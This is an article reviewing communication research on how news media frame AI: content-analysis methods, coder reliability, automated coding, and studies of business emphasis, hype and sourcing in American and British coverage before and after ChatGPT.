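# What the News Emphasizes When It Covers Artificial Intelligence

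## News frames and how researchers measure them

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of general news in the 2010s, and researchers in communication science, political science and computing soon began to study the coverage. They study whether journalists emphasize products and company profits, effects on jobs, everyday harms such as biased decisions and lost privacy, or the chance of a catastrophe. Some also ask whether that emphasis changes what the public thinks and which issues governments address.

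The field takes both its theory and its main method, content analysis, from older research on elections, wars and epidemics. In content analysis, researchers sort a defined set of texts, called the corpus, into categories by stated rules and count how many fall into each. A result such as "4% of articles mention human extinction" depends on which outlets, search words and categories the researchers chose and how they calculated the percentage, so readers need to know those choices to interpret it.

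### Frames and agendas

A news frame is the aspect of a subject that a story selects and stresses, and that suggests how to understand or judge the subject. De Vreese and Lecheler point out in *Framing Theory* that scholars have never settled on one definition, but many studies of AI coverage use the one from Entman's *Framing* (1993). He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though many do only some of these. His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news: the problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgment was that this was atheistic aggression, and the remedy was US support for the other side.

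Suppose a company announces an AI system that can answer all of a retailer's customer emails for a week without human supervision. One newspaper covers this as a product launch, with the price, the release date, a comparison with a rival's system and a quote from the chief executive. That story presents almost no problem, except perhaps that competitors have fallen behind. A second paper opens with a woman who has answered such emails for eleven years. In this story, the problem is lost work, the cause is an employer trying to save money, and a union official asks for retraining funds. A third paper opens with a researcher who focuses on the lack of supervision. She calls the system a step toward machines that people cannot stop, and she wants a law against leaving such systems unsupervised. Her subject is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss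 of human control. All three stories may be accurate, but they differ in what they put first, whom they quote and what they leave out. Entman thought the omissions could matter as much as what was included.

The best-known evidence that framing influences people comes from outside journalism. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease that would kill 600 people. When they said a program would save 200 of them, 72% of subjects chose it over a gamble. When they said 400 would die under the same program, 22% chose it. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but stories about AI rarely are. The launch story and the jobs story give readers different things to weigh, which scholars call emphasis framing, so the disease result does not directly apply to them. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove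 that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas.

Framing concerns how reporters present an issue, while agenda-setting is the effect of the amount of coverage on which issues the public or politicians think important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested agenda-setting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters which issues concerned them most, and the voters' answers closely matched the previous month's news coverage. More than 300 studies had followed by the time McCombs wrote a later overview, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*. Most comparisons of issue rankings in the news and among the public found a correlation of 0.50 or higher, where 1 means the same order.

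Such a correlation cannot show which ranking influences the other, and both may follow events. Experiments can help separate these possibilities. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed people television news with heavy coverage of an issue such as defense or inflation, and those viewers then gave the president's record on that issue more weight in their overall opinion of him. But even relentless coverage of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal failed to turn the US public against the president because, McCombs argues, people did not think the affair was relevant to how he governed. Researchers have since extended the theory from issues to their attributes, so heavy coverage of AI and jobs might lead readers to think both that AI matters and that jobs are the part that matters. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) observed that this brings agenda-setting closer to framing.

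### Topic, frame and tone

The three stories about the email system share a topic but differ in frame. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) define a topic as the manifest subject, which is an issue or event, and a frame as the perspective through which the writer presents it. Tone is separate from both and describes whether a text is positive, neutral or negative. So the launch story could be negative if the reviewer found that the system insulted customers, and the jobs story could be positive if the retailer had vacancies that nobody wanted.

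Studies often confuse frames with topics. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) complains that some researchers claim to have found frames when they have a list of topics. This matters because knowing that 30% of articles deal with employment does not show whether reporters presented AI as a threat to work or as a cure for labor shortages. Even Chuan and colleagues, who defined their terms carefully, listed "Threat" as a topic alongside "Education", though a threat is more a way of judging AI than a subject. Entman objected to coders who measure tone by simply adding up positive and negative statements, because a headline then counts the same as a remark in the nineteenth paragraph.

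### The steps of a content analysis

Researchers begin by choosing outlets and dates. Chuan and colleagues took five widely read American dailies from January 2009 to September 16, 2018, so their results don't cover television or ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Well over half of the 2,485 articles they found came from *The New York Times*. Larger studies start from databases of online news and discard or fail to retrieve most of the articles. For a 27-country study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected links to 1,218,058 articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept 163,314 from national news outlets with a usable rating of political leaning, and managed to download 42,853. They couldn't download the rest because of paywalls, sign-up walls and dead links, so free news sites weigh more heavily in the results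 than in the press as a whole.

Researchers then choose a search query. Chuan and colleagues used the single phrase "artificial intelligence", which misses articles that mention only chatbots or facial recognition. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) built a list of 40 terms for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a six-country study covering the same dates as the larger one. They extracted the most frequent word sequences from *New York Times* articles containing "A.I." or "Artificial Intelligence" and picked 31 by hand. The other nine came from articles in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. A longer list misses fewer articles, but terms from reports of failures may skew the corpus toward failures. Graves-Sandriman used a narrower search, requiring "generative AI" or a close variant in the headline or opening lines, and ended up with 240 British articles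 through the end of 2023.

Any broad query also returns articles that only mention AI in passing, such as a profile of an actor whose next film has a robot in it. Researchers can remove these by reading the articles, requiring the term in the headline, or using a program. They also discard press releases and copies on aggregator sites. Chuan and colleagues did not remove passing mentions. They sampled 399 articles from all those that contained the search phrase, keeping each newspaper's and each year's share of the total.

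The codebook lists the categories and the rules for assigning them. Chuan and colleagues' codebook covered topics, types of risk and benefit, tone and the kinds of people reporters quoted. It also included two pairs of frames from earlier research, personal or societal (one person's experience or the consequences for everyone) and episodic or thematic (a single event or a wider trend). Small rules matter a good deal. Chuan and colleagues recorded the dominant topic of each article and, separately, every topic in it, so a story on chip sales that ends with a paragraph on ethics adds to the ethics count only in the second tally.

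Researchers can take categories from earlier studies, which makes results easy to compare, or develop them by reading a batch of the articles, which catches frames specific to the subject. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) took the second approach to US coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic, for which no ready-made list existed. They acknowledge the risk of "coder frames", which arise when coders find in the text what they expected to find.

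### Whether the coders agree

Inter-coder reliability is how far independent coders agree beyond chance. To measure it, researchers have two or more people code the same articles without consulting each other. The obvious yardstick is the percentage of articles on which they agree, and Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject it as flawed in nearly every important respect. They recommend Krippendorff's alpha, for which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

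α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Two coders might check 100 articles for an extinction frame. Both say yes to 5 articles and no to 85, and they disagree on the other 10, with each coder saying yes to 5 of them. The observed disagreement is 0.10. Their 200 judgments include 20 yeses and 180 noes. If those judgments were paired at random, the probability of a mismatch in any pair would be 2 × 180 × 20 ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.181, or about 0.45.

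Two coders who both answer no for almost every article will agree on almost all of them, which accounts for most of the 90% agreement. Of the 15 articles that at least one coder flagged, they agreed on 5. If the frame had been common, with both coders finding it in 45 articles, neither finding it in another 45, and the same 10 disagreements, alpha would have been 0.80. Many researchers treat 0.8 as the mark of good data and roughly 0.67 as the lowest acceptable score. Rare frames are hard to measure because a few disagreements lower alpha much more than they would for a common frame.

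Some indices hide this difficulty. Chuan and colleagues had three graduate students code 40 articles and reported an average of 0.8 on Perreault and Leigh's formula, which corrects only for the number of available categories. Hayes and Krippendorff object that rarely used categories inflate the result, and in the extinction example the formula gives 0.89 where alpha gives 0.45. An average over many variables can also hide a low score on one of them. Chuan and colleagues' figures for common topics are therefore more trustworthy than their figures for rare ones.

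A very high alpha also needs scrutiny. In the 27-country study, two of the authors reached 0.97 on 1,060 items, but the items were short summaries of harms that a language model had already extracted from the articles. Agreeing on a sentence is presumably easier than agreeing on a whole article. Coders can also agree perfectly on a category that fails to capture what the researcher meant to measure, which is a validity problem that no reliability score detects.

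### Programs in place of coders

The simplest program counts words. A researcher lists terms for a frame, such as "extinction" and "doomsday", and the program marks every article that contains one. It can apply the same rule to any number of articles. But it also marks an article about AI that tracks species at risk of extinction, and misses one that describes machines escaping human control without using a listed term. Graves-Sandriman searched for 235 words and phrases, then checked all the articles by hand and removed matches where the writer had negated or questioned the word or used it in another sense. This check is feasible for a few hundred articles but not for 40,000.

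A topic model needs no list. It groups words that tend to occur in the same articles. In the most common version, latent Dirichlet allocation, each group is a set of probabilities over words and each article is a mixture of groups. One group might give high probability to "shares", "investors" and "quarter". The researcher reads the most probable words and gives the group a name such as "business". These groups are not necessarily frames, as *OpenFraming* (2020), a paper on a web tool for frame analysis, notes. *Framing in the Presence of Supporting Data* (2024), on US economic news, explains that a distribution over words does not capture how a writer presents an issue. A topic model could well put all three stories about the email system in the same group.

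Language models come closer to reading the articles. Researchers can train a small one, such as BERT, on articles that people have already coded, so that it learns to reproduce their labels. Or they can give a large generative model each article and the codebook's definitions and ask for a label, without training it. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, found that the best cheap models matched 97–99% of the reference labels on 1,000 short posts about academic research, and that several top models could code 50,000 posts for a few dollars. But other AI models had written those posts, and Haman assigned a reference label only when three leading models agreed on it, so the test leaves out borderline cases, which are common in news framing. On their mpox articles, Kunjar and colleagues found that human coders consistently did better than generative models, and that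 in some tasks small trained models did too. Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The reliability of the published studies of AI news, however, depends on the models they used, which for both studies by Allaham and colleagues was GPT-4o.

Haman's review of earlier work also raises the concern that a model's mistakes may not be random. If a model misreads opinionated articles more often than dry ones, researchers who compare a tabloid with a business daily will count its errors as a difference in coverage.

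To check a program, researchers code a few hundred items by hand and compare labels. Precision is the share of the program's yeses that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and low precision or low recall pulls it down. Suppose that 40 items in a hand-coded sample concern extinction, and that a program labels 48 items as extinction, 36 of them correctly. Its recall is 36 ÷ 40, or 0.90, its precision is 36 ÷ 48, or 0.75, and its F1 is about 0.82. That F1 is respectable, but counting the program's labels would overstate the number of extinction items by a fifth. In the 27-country study, GPT-4o had a similar imbalance on a few categories, with recall of 0.70 or more but precision only in the low to mid 0.60s.

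When there are many categories, researchers often report macro F1, the plain average of the categories' F1 scores. It was 0.60 in the 27-country study, and Allaham and colleagues analyzed only the six categories in which recall reached 0.7. In their six-country study, macro F1 was 0.90, and category scores ranged from 0.76 for risks in how people interact with AI to 1.00 for safety failures and limitations of AI systems. Both studies used the same model, but it had 31 categories in the larger study and seven in the smaller, which probably explains much of the gap.

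### The base of a share

Even when a count is perfect, the percentage depends on its base, which is the number the count is divided by. Suppose 1,000 articles mention AI, 400 of those are about AI, 160 of those 400 report a harm, and 16 of those 160 mention extinction. Those 16 articles are 10% of the articles about AI that report a harm, 4% of all the articles about AI, and 1.6% of the articles that mention AI.

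| Base | Articles in the base | Share that mention extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All articles that mention AI | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| Articles about AI | 400 | 4% |
| Articles about AI that report a harm | 160 | 10% |

Critics can correctly quote the 10% to argue that the press is obsessed with doom, or the 1.6% to argue that it is complacent. None of the three figures gives the share of articles with an extinction frame, since some of the 16 may mention extinction in one sentence only to dismiss it.

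Published studies calculate percentages from different totals. Chuan and colleagues divide by all the articles in their sample, including those that report no harm. The 27-country study divides by only the 16,312 articles in which GPT-4o found a negative impact. These were 38% of the articles the researchers had downloaded, so a 10% share in that study would be 3.8% of the downloaded articles. Someone who compared the two sets of percentages without converting them would conclude that the press grew far more alarmed between 2018 and 2022, even if coverage had not changed.

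## Studies in which people read and coded the articles

### Products and business

Business was the most common subject of American news about AI in the 2010s. Chuan and colleagues sampled 399 articles from January 2009 to September 2018, and business was the dominant topic in 143 of them. The paper gives this as 35.1%, though 143 of 399 is 35.8%. Science and technology came next with 96 articles, then politics and policy with 49. When the coders recorded every topic in an article, business appeared in 66% and science and technology in 45%. These figures don't separate out product news, because a report on a new AI application could be coded as either business or science and technology.

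In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analyzed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on a new industry product, announcement or initiative that included AI, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

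Both teams also counted sources, but in different ways. In the American sample, 65% of articles cited at least one person from a company, 29% cited a scientist and 24% cited an expert from outside the sciences, such as an ethicist. The British figure for industry is 33%, but accounts differ on what it measures. The Reuters Institute's summary describes it as the share of articles based on industry sources. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes it as industry's share of all the sources the team identified. His version is probably right, since the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* puts academics at around 17% of sources, and the summary says that industry had nearly twice as many sources as academia. If so, the two figures don't show that American reporters relied more on companies. An article that quotes one executive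 and two professors would count in full toward the American 65%, but only one of its three sources would count toward the British 33%.

Ethics was a minor topic in the American sample until 2018, when it appeared in 27% of articles, up from 8% in 2017. Chuan and colleagues thought most of this coverage was shallow, because reporters tended to mention a general worry about privacy or misuse in the headline, introduction or last paragraph without discussing it further. Even so, when the coders rated how specifically each article discussed a risk or benefit, five kinds of risk, including job loss and privacy, scored higher than any benefit, though threats to human existence scored low.

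Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), in *AI in the headlines*, looked only at how the media portrayed ethical issues. According to their university's interview with them, NC State's *How we write about AI ethics* (2020), they found that reporters were doing a good job with a complex set of questions but could improve. The journal received the manuscript in December 2018, so most of the coverage they studied probably dates from that year or earlier.

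### Three American newspapers in the year before ChatGPT

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, report on articles from July 1, 2021 to June 30, 2022. The paper came out in January 2026, but every article it analyzes in depth is older than ChatGPT, so its findings describe how journalists wrote about AI before they encountered the technology most people now think of as AI.

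Researchers searched a news database for online articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* that had AI as a main subject. They kept the 208 that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students then coded 40 variables, and agreement between them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was generally above 0.80. The central variable was whether an article gave more weight to the benefits of AI or to its costs, which included risks, failures and other difficulties.

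Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. In the remaining 17%, neither dominated or neither appeared. Eighteen percent of the articles mentioned only benefits, and 15% mentioned only costs. The three newspapers differed a good deal.

| Newspaper | Articles | Benefits dominant | Costs dominant | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
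| *The New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% | 18% |
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% | 21% |

The overall lead for benefits comes entirely from the *Journal*, a business daily that supplied almost half the articles. In the other two papers together, costs dominated in 50 articles and benefits in 37. If each newspaper counted equally, the averages would be nearly the same, at about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

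The most common complaint, made in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight appeared in 27%, concerns about bias and inequality in 25%, and concerns about surveillance or privacy in 20%. On the positive side, 57% described AI that worked well, 29% an economic benefit and 25% an improvement to people's lives. The *Post* wrote more about regulation and ethics, the *Times* more about technical limits, and the *Journal* more about economic gains.

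Only five of the 208 articles mentioned a fear of mass job losses. This surprised the authors, because the fear had been prominent in the 2010s. Chuan and colleagues had found that job loss was one of the three most discussed risks in the articles they studied. Some of the 208 articles welcomed AI's slow progress because it preserved jobs. Studies of coverage since 2022 report different findings on job fears. Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned threats to humanity's existence.

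### What counts as hype

Vicsek and colleagues call coverage hype when two conditions are both met. First, writers speak of revolutions and breakthroughs, use many superlatives, or compare AI with the mastery of fire or electricity. Second, media attention is rising. If coverage also takes up a substantial part of all news, they call it massive-scale hype.

The year they studied did not clearly meet either condition. Most articles contained no hype language, and where it appeared, it was usually a sentence or two connected to someone in the industry with a stake in the product. Language of disappointment was more common. A *Times* article presented Watson, IBM's heavily advertised AI system, as a lesson in hubris, and the *Journal* ran whole articles criticizing AI hype, even though its coverage was favorable overall. The number of articles had also fallen since 2019. The researchers call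 this a period of disillusionment, in which expectations are still more positive than negative but well short of hyperbole.

Reporters also wrote mostly about the present, the main focus of 90% of the articles. Articles that dealt only with the present stressed costs (48%) more often than benefits (39%). In the 41% of articles that compared the present with the future, most writers expected improvement in at least some respects.

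The definition has some odd consequences. Because the second condition concerns the trend in coverage, the same gushing article could be part of a hype phase in 2023 but not in 2022. The choice of baseline also matters. The authors acknowledge that coverage in the year they studied was low compared with 2019 but high compared with the early 2010s. They count only positive exaggeration as hype, but suggest that later research should add "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with predictions of catastrophe. The definition also excludes sober articles that repeat a company's figures without checking them, though many critics of the press would object to such articles.

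### Who speaks

In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker coded each frame in an article together with the person who expressed it, so their data can show whether favorable remarks came from an executive quoted in the article or from someone else. The articles came from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and were published between November 14, 2020 and November 17, 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Eleven coders started with 2,594 articles and discarded those that mentioned AI without interpreting it, such as event listings. They recorded 6,841 frames in the remaining 1,588.

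Journalists writing in their own voice supplied 63% of the frames, business people 13%, scientists 12% and politicians 3%. Of the frames that did not come from journalists, business people supplied 36%, scientists 31% and politicians 9%. Scientists' share was much closer to that of business people than in the 2018 British study by Brennen and colleagues. However, that study counted sources, while Zai and colleagues counted frames, so a source who supplied several frames carries more weight in their results.

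The most common frame, at 35.5%, was progress, which presents AI as a practical help with everyday problems or, in its negative version, as a tool for doing harm. Scientific and technical uncertainty followed with 16% and economic consequences with 13%. The authors call ethics and morality the least common of their six frames and urge journalists to quote more philosophers, legal scholars and social scientists. But their breakdown by speaker lists 588 frames about ethics and only 301 about public accountability, which covers regulation and responsibility, so public accountability may have been rarer, though neither was common.

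Agreement between coders, measured with Brennan and Prediger's kappa, was 0.70 for frames and 0.72 for speakers. This coefficient has the same weakness with rare categories as Chuan and colleagues' formula, so the figures for rare frames and rare speakers are less reliable.

Zai and colleagues then had programs do the same work. To find the speakers, they used named entity recognition, in which a program picks out the names of people and organizations. They kept the names that were the grammatical subject of a sentence, and two of the authors sorted them into types. The results were very different:

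| Speaker | Share when people coded | Share when a program coded |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The program could not distinguish people who spoke in an article from people who were only mentioned. If an article said that the president visited a chip factory, the program counted the president. The reporter who wrote the article supplies most of its interpretation but is rarely named in it. The automated figures suggested that politicians led the debate about AI in 2021, but people who read the same articles found that politicians said almost nothing in them.

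To identify the frames, the researchers used a topic model that also estimates whether the words around a topic are positive or negative. They generated 100 topics and assigned each to a frame based on its 15 most characteristic words. The top of the ranking was similar to that from human coding, with progress first at 30%. But human coders found that favorable versions of the progress and economic frames clearly outnumbered unfavorable ones, while the program's results showed the reverse. The researchers attribute this difference to the program's reliance on combinations of words without their context. A favorable article about software that detects cancer early, for instance, is full of words like "tumor" and "death". They suggest that language models might partly overcome this problem.

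### British coverage in 2023

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines that British news outlets published between January 1 and May 30, 2023. Each headline contained a term such as "ChatGPT", "AI" or "OpenAI". They developed six themes by reading the headlines and left a few headlines unclassified.

The largest theme was impending danger, at 37% of headlines, followed by explanation (26%), positive capabilities (13%) and negative capabilities (11%). Humorous headlines and journalists' experiments with chatbots made up 4% each. Danger headlines warned of harm to come, while those about negative capabilities mostly reported things that had already gone wrong, such as a chatbot's false claim that a mayor had been in prison. The danger theme ranged from a forecast that AI would put a quarter of jobs at risk to Musk's talk of annihilation,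 so the 37% doesn't measure how often headlines mentioned extinction.

Roe and Perkins had no category for product news, which is why it seems almost absent from these results. They put product launches and upgrades, such as "Microsoft adds ChatGPT-like tech into search engine Bing", under explanation, along with articles telling readers what a chatbot is. Other product news is spread across the remaining themes. A headline about Google's share price falling after its chatbot made a mistake went into negative capabilities, and "Elon Musk to launch 'TruthGPT' after warning of danger of 'annihilation'" went into impending danger. Under the rules of the 2018 British study, that last article would very likely have counted as industry news, since it announces a product.

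The studies therefore can't support a simple trend in business coverage. They counted quite different things:

| Study | Dates of the articles | What comes closest to business or product news | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | January 2009 – September 2018 | Business and the economy as the dominant topic | 36% of articles |
| Brennen and colleagues | Eight months, published 2018 | Focus on an industry product, announcement or initiative | Nearly 60% of articles |
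| Zai and colleagues | November 2020 – November 2022 | Economic consequences as a frame | 13% of frames |
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 – June 2022 | Any mention of an economic benefit | 29% of articles |
| Roe and Perkins | January – May 2023 | Explanations, including product updates | 26% of headlines |

The 13% is low partly because coders would usually put a story about a useful new product under progress. In Vicsek and colleagues' corpus, 155 of the 208 articles cited someone from a company, which suggests that the 29% greatly understates the presence of business.

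Headlines are also a poor guide to what articles say. Editors write them to attract attention, and headlines are too short to include qualifications that the articles might contain. Roe and Perkins do not report inter-coder reliability, and they acknowledge that their own interpretation could have introduced bias. Some of their categories are so similar that another pair of readers could sort the headlines differently.

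Graves-Sandriman counted words in whole articles and checked the counts by hand, but she covered only 240 articles, all on generative AI and dated March 13 to December 31, 2023. She chose her themes after reading 20 of the articles closely. Words that present the technology as revolutionary, such as "transform" and "breakthrough", appeared in 64% of the articles. A third of the articles described it as mainstream, 31% as advanced, 27% as important and 23% as easy to use. Positive words appeared in more articles than negative words, but concerns appeared in substantially more articles than benefits. Writers tended to mention benefits vaguely, as "opportunities", but named specific concerns, chiefly misinformation and a threat to human existence.

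Hype may have increased sharply since 2021–22, when it was scarce in the American papers, but Graves-Sandriman's 64% can't establish that because the two studies measured hype differently. She counts an article if it contains one matching word that survives her check, whereas Vicsek and colleagues' coders looked for extremely positive or grandiose expectations. An article that says generative AI could transform homework, and then raises concerns about cheating, would be in her count but probably not in theirs.

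### Whether sources set the tone

The clearest pattern in Vicsek and colleagues' data is that benefits dominated more often in articles that quoted people invested in an AI product. The team classed anyone involved in a product as invested, including university researchers describing their own systems as well as company staff. Benefits dominated in 71% of the 52 articles that quoted only invested people, 46% of the 115 that also quoted others, and 12% of the 41 that quoted no invested person.

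One explanation is that an article's sources determine its tone. A company's engineers describe what their system does well, the reporter has nobody else to call, and the article comes out favorable. If this is right, also interviewing an independent expert would make the coverage more critical. Another explanation is that the type of story determines both the sources and the tone. When an editor assigns an article on a product launch, the news is a benefit and the obvious source is the company. An article on police use of facial recognition starts from a problem, so the reporter calls a civil liberties group.

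A made-up example shows how large a gap the second explanation can produce. Suppose 80% of 100 launch stories and 10% of 100 policy stories are favorable, regardless of whom the reporters quote. Reporters quote only the company in 60 of the launch stories and 10 of the policy stories. Then 49 of the 70 company-only stories are favorable, or 70%, compared with 41 of the other 130, or 32%. The gap is 38 percentage points even though the sources have no effect.

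In Chuan and colleagues' study, tone varied with story type. Of the 143 business articles, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. Of the 25 articles mainly about ethics, 3 mentioned only benefits and 12 only risks. This is partly a matter of definition, since an article about ethics is usually about an ethical problem.

The way Vicsek and colleagues grouped the articles also mixes differences in sources with differences in story type. An article about surveillance in general may not discuss a particular product, and so may have no invested person to quote. The group of 41 also includes articles that quoted nobody, and the corpus contains opinion pieces, including a *Washington Post* essay by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two former Google researchers, that attacks AI hype. Such an essay is critical because of who wrote it and why, and the lack of a company spokesperson has little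 to do with it.

Still, story type doesn't explain all of the evidence. Costs dominated in 21% of the articles that quoted only invested people, and a close reading of these showed that the journalists had added their own objections. The share was 38% in *The New York Times* and 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*. Only 52 articles across all three papers fall into this group, so both percentages rest on small numbers. They do suggest that a reporter can write a critical article using only company quotes, and that some newspapers encourage this more than others.

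Zai and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. Three of their frames have a favorable and an unfavorable version: progress, economic consequences, and "boon and bane", which covers visions of AI as salvation or doom. Across all three, business speakers took the favorable side 85% of the time. Journalists speaking in their own voice were nearly as favorable, at 78%, about the same as scientists at 77%. The figure for interest groups, citizens and experts from outside science was 61%. Counting only quotations therefore misses most of the favorable material. Sources may still have influenced what journalists wrote in their own voice, because coders can't tell when a reporter is paraphrasing a press release.

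In the American papers, articles that quoted a politician or official were among the most negative, with costs dominant in 63% and benefits in 14%. Yet when Zai and colleagues coded what politicians themselves said, 75% of their frames with a clear side were favorable. The comparison is rough because the countries and outlets differ, and because remarks about regulation usually fell into a frame with no favorable or unfavorable version. Reporters probably call politicians when a story is about a problem, so the politicians may not be the ones who make it negative.

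By 2023, the link between industry and good news had also weakened. Two of the three danger headlines that Roe and Perkins give as examples are about warnings from people who run AI companies. In one, Musk warns of annihilation, and in the other, the head of OpenAI tells US senators that AI could do significant harm.

A proper test would compare articles of the same type, such as launch stories with and without an independent source, and ideally articles about the same launch. None of these studies does that. Vicsek and colleagues have published their anonymized data, so someone could at least separate product stories from the rest, although dividing 208 articles further would soon leave very small groups. The contrast between 71% and 12% probably exaggerates how much adding a source would change a given article. Judging by the *Times* figure, the reporter's own willingness to object may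 matter as much.

Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits also outnumbered costs, by 43% to 34%, in articles citing researchers and engineers from outside companies. One reason they give is that many of these people were describing systems they were building themselves. This complicates the common remedy of quoting academic researchers. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* argues that they can give an independent view, often distinct from industry's. But a professor seeking a grant for a prototype also has an interest in promoting it, so a source's relation to the product matters more than who employs them.

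### Is the coverage uncritical?

Nielsen, who co-wrote the 2018 British study, argues that research shows AI coverage to be led by industry and generally positive, with reporters often taking claims at face value. He was responding to the many people in the technology industry who complain in private of relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. He cites a Canadian report that found AI covered more as business than as science, with very few critical voices. He also cites a review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors, which found that most reported a strong increase in coverage together with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen notes that such studies generally predate the surge of interest in generative AI, and that early work on British headlines, by Roe and Perkins, seems closer to the opposite complaint, that the press spreads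 panic.

The review is good evidence that coverage before ChatGPT leaned positive, and Vicsek and colleagues' overall figures are consistent with that. The review is weaker evidence that coverage was uncritical, because a favorable article may be accurate, and coding its tone doesn't involve checking whether the product works. Showing that reporters were credulous would require comparing what they wrote with what was known at the time.

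For *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read and coded a selection of more than 50 articles from *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. The pitfalls include treating company spokespeople as neutral, reusing the wording of press releases, leaving limitations to the end, and quoting an accuracy figure without explaining how it was calculated. One example is a December 2019 *Times* feature on Bakpax, a product for schools. The reporter relied almost entirely on company spokespeople and played down the work that teachers did to keep the system running. Bakpax shut down in May 2022. Another example is a September 2019 CNN article, which reported that AI might match medical specialists at diagnosis. The underlying review had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices,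 and an expert said near the end of the article that this was the real message.

These cases are convincing, but Kapoor and Narayanan do not describe a random sample or say how often each pitfall occurred. At least one item on their list did not hold up as a general description of coverage. They criticize pictures of humanoid robots, but in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues found that human figures, rather than robots, dominated. They checked 818 images from six German print outlets, published in 2019 and in 2022–23. Kapoor and Narayanan also treat it as an error to describe AI systems as acting without human supervision. That was usually an exaggeration in 2022, but AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so an article that says so may be correct.

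Critics warn most about journalists' dependence on interested sources, and Vicsek and colleagues' corpus allows a rough estimate of how common it is. Exactly a quarter of the articles quoted only people invested in the product, and in about a fifth of those the journalist stressed the costs anyway. Only 18% of all the articles mentioned benefits and no costs. So three of the most prestigious American newspapers depended on interested sources regularly, but not in most articles. The same may not be true of cheaper or more specialized outlets, and Vicsek and colleagues warn that the *Times* and the *Post* may be more critical than most.

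Articles can also be cautious about the technology but deferential to the companies. In the British articles from 2023 that Graves-Sandriman studied, concerns outnumbered benefits, but the 20 articles she read closely contained little criticism of the firms involved, and writers used names such as Google and Microsoft to show that the technology was important. Roe and Perkins think many headlines about AI's dangers were sensational. A reporter who repeats an executive's prediction of catastrophe without asking for evidence is as uncritical as one who repeats a sales claim, though most of these studies would code the first article as negative and the second as positive.

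## Studies comparing coverage before and after ChatGPT

Several teams have applied one method to articles from before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. Such studies are needed to show what ChatGPT changed, because the American articles from 2021–22 and the British headlines from 2023 come from different countries and the researchers sorted them by different rules. The teams agree that the amount of coverage jumped, but not on whether the way journalists wrote about AI also changed sharply.

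### How much coverage there is

Vicsek and colleagues counted many more articles than they coded. They counted every online article in the same three American dailies from 2010 to 2024 that the ProQuest news database listed with AI as a main subject. Very few appeared each year until 2015. The number rose steadily from about 2016 to a peak in 2019, fell unevenly, recovered, and then rose sharply in 2023.

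*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) found a slightly earlier peak, in 2018. It covers 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and two technology outlets, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. The number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, while Vicsek and colleagues' curve barely moved over the same years. The two results are compatible because the number of articles started very low and was still small after quadrupling, and because technology outlets probably took up the subject sooner than general newspapers. The articles also grew longer, from an average of 1,003 words in 2010 to 1,394 in 2020.

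ChatGPT therefore launched during a lull in coverage. Before-and-after studies use the months just before the launch as their baseline, so the growth they find looks larger than it would if measured from the 2019 peak.

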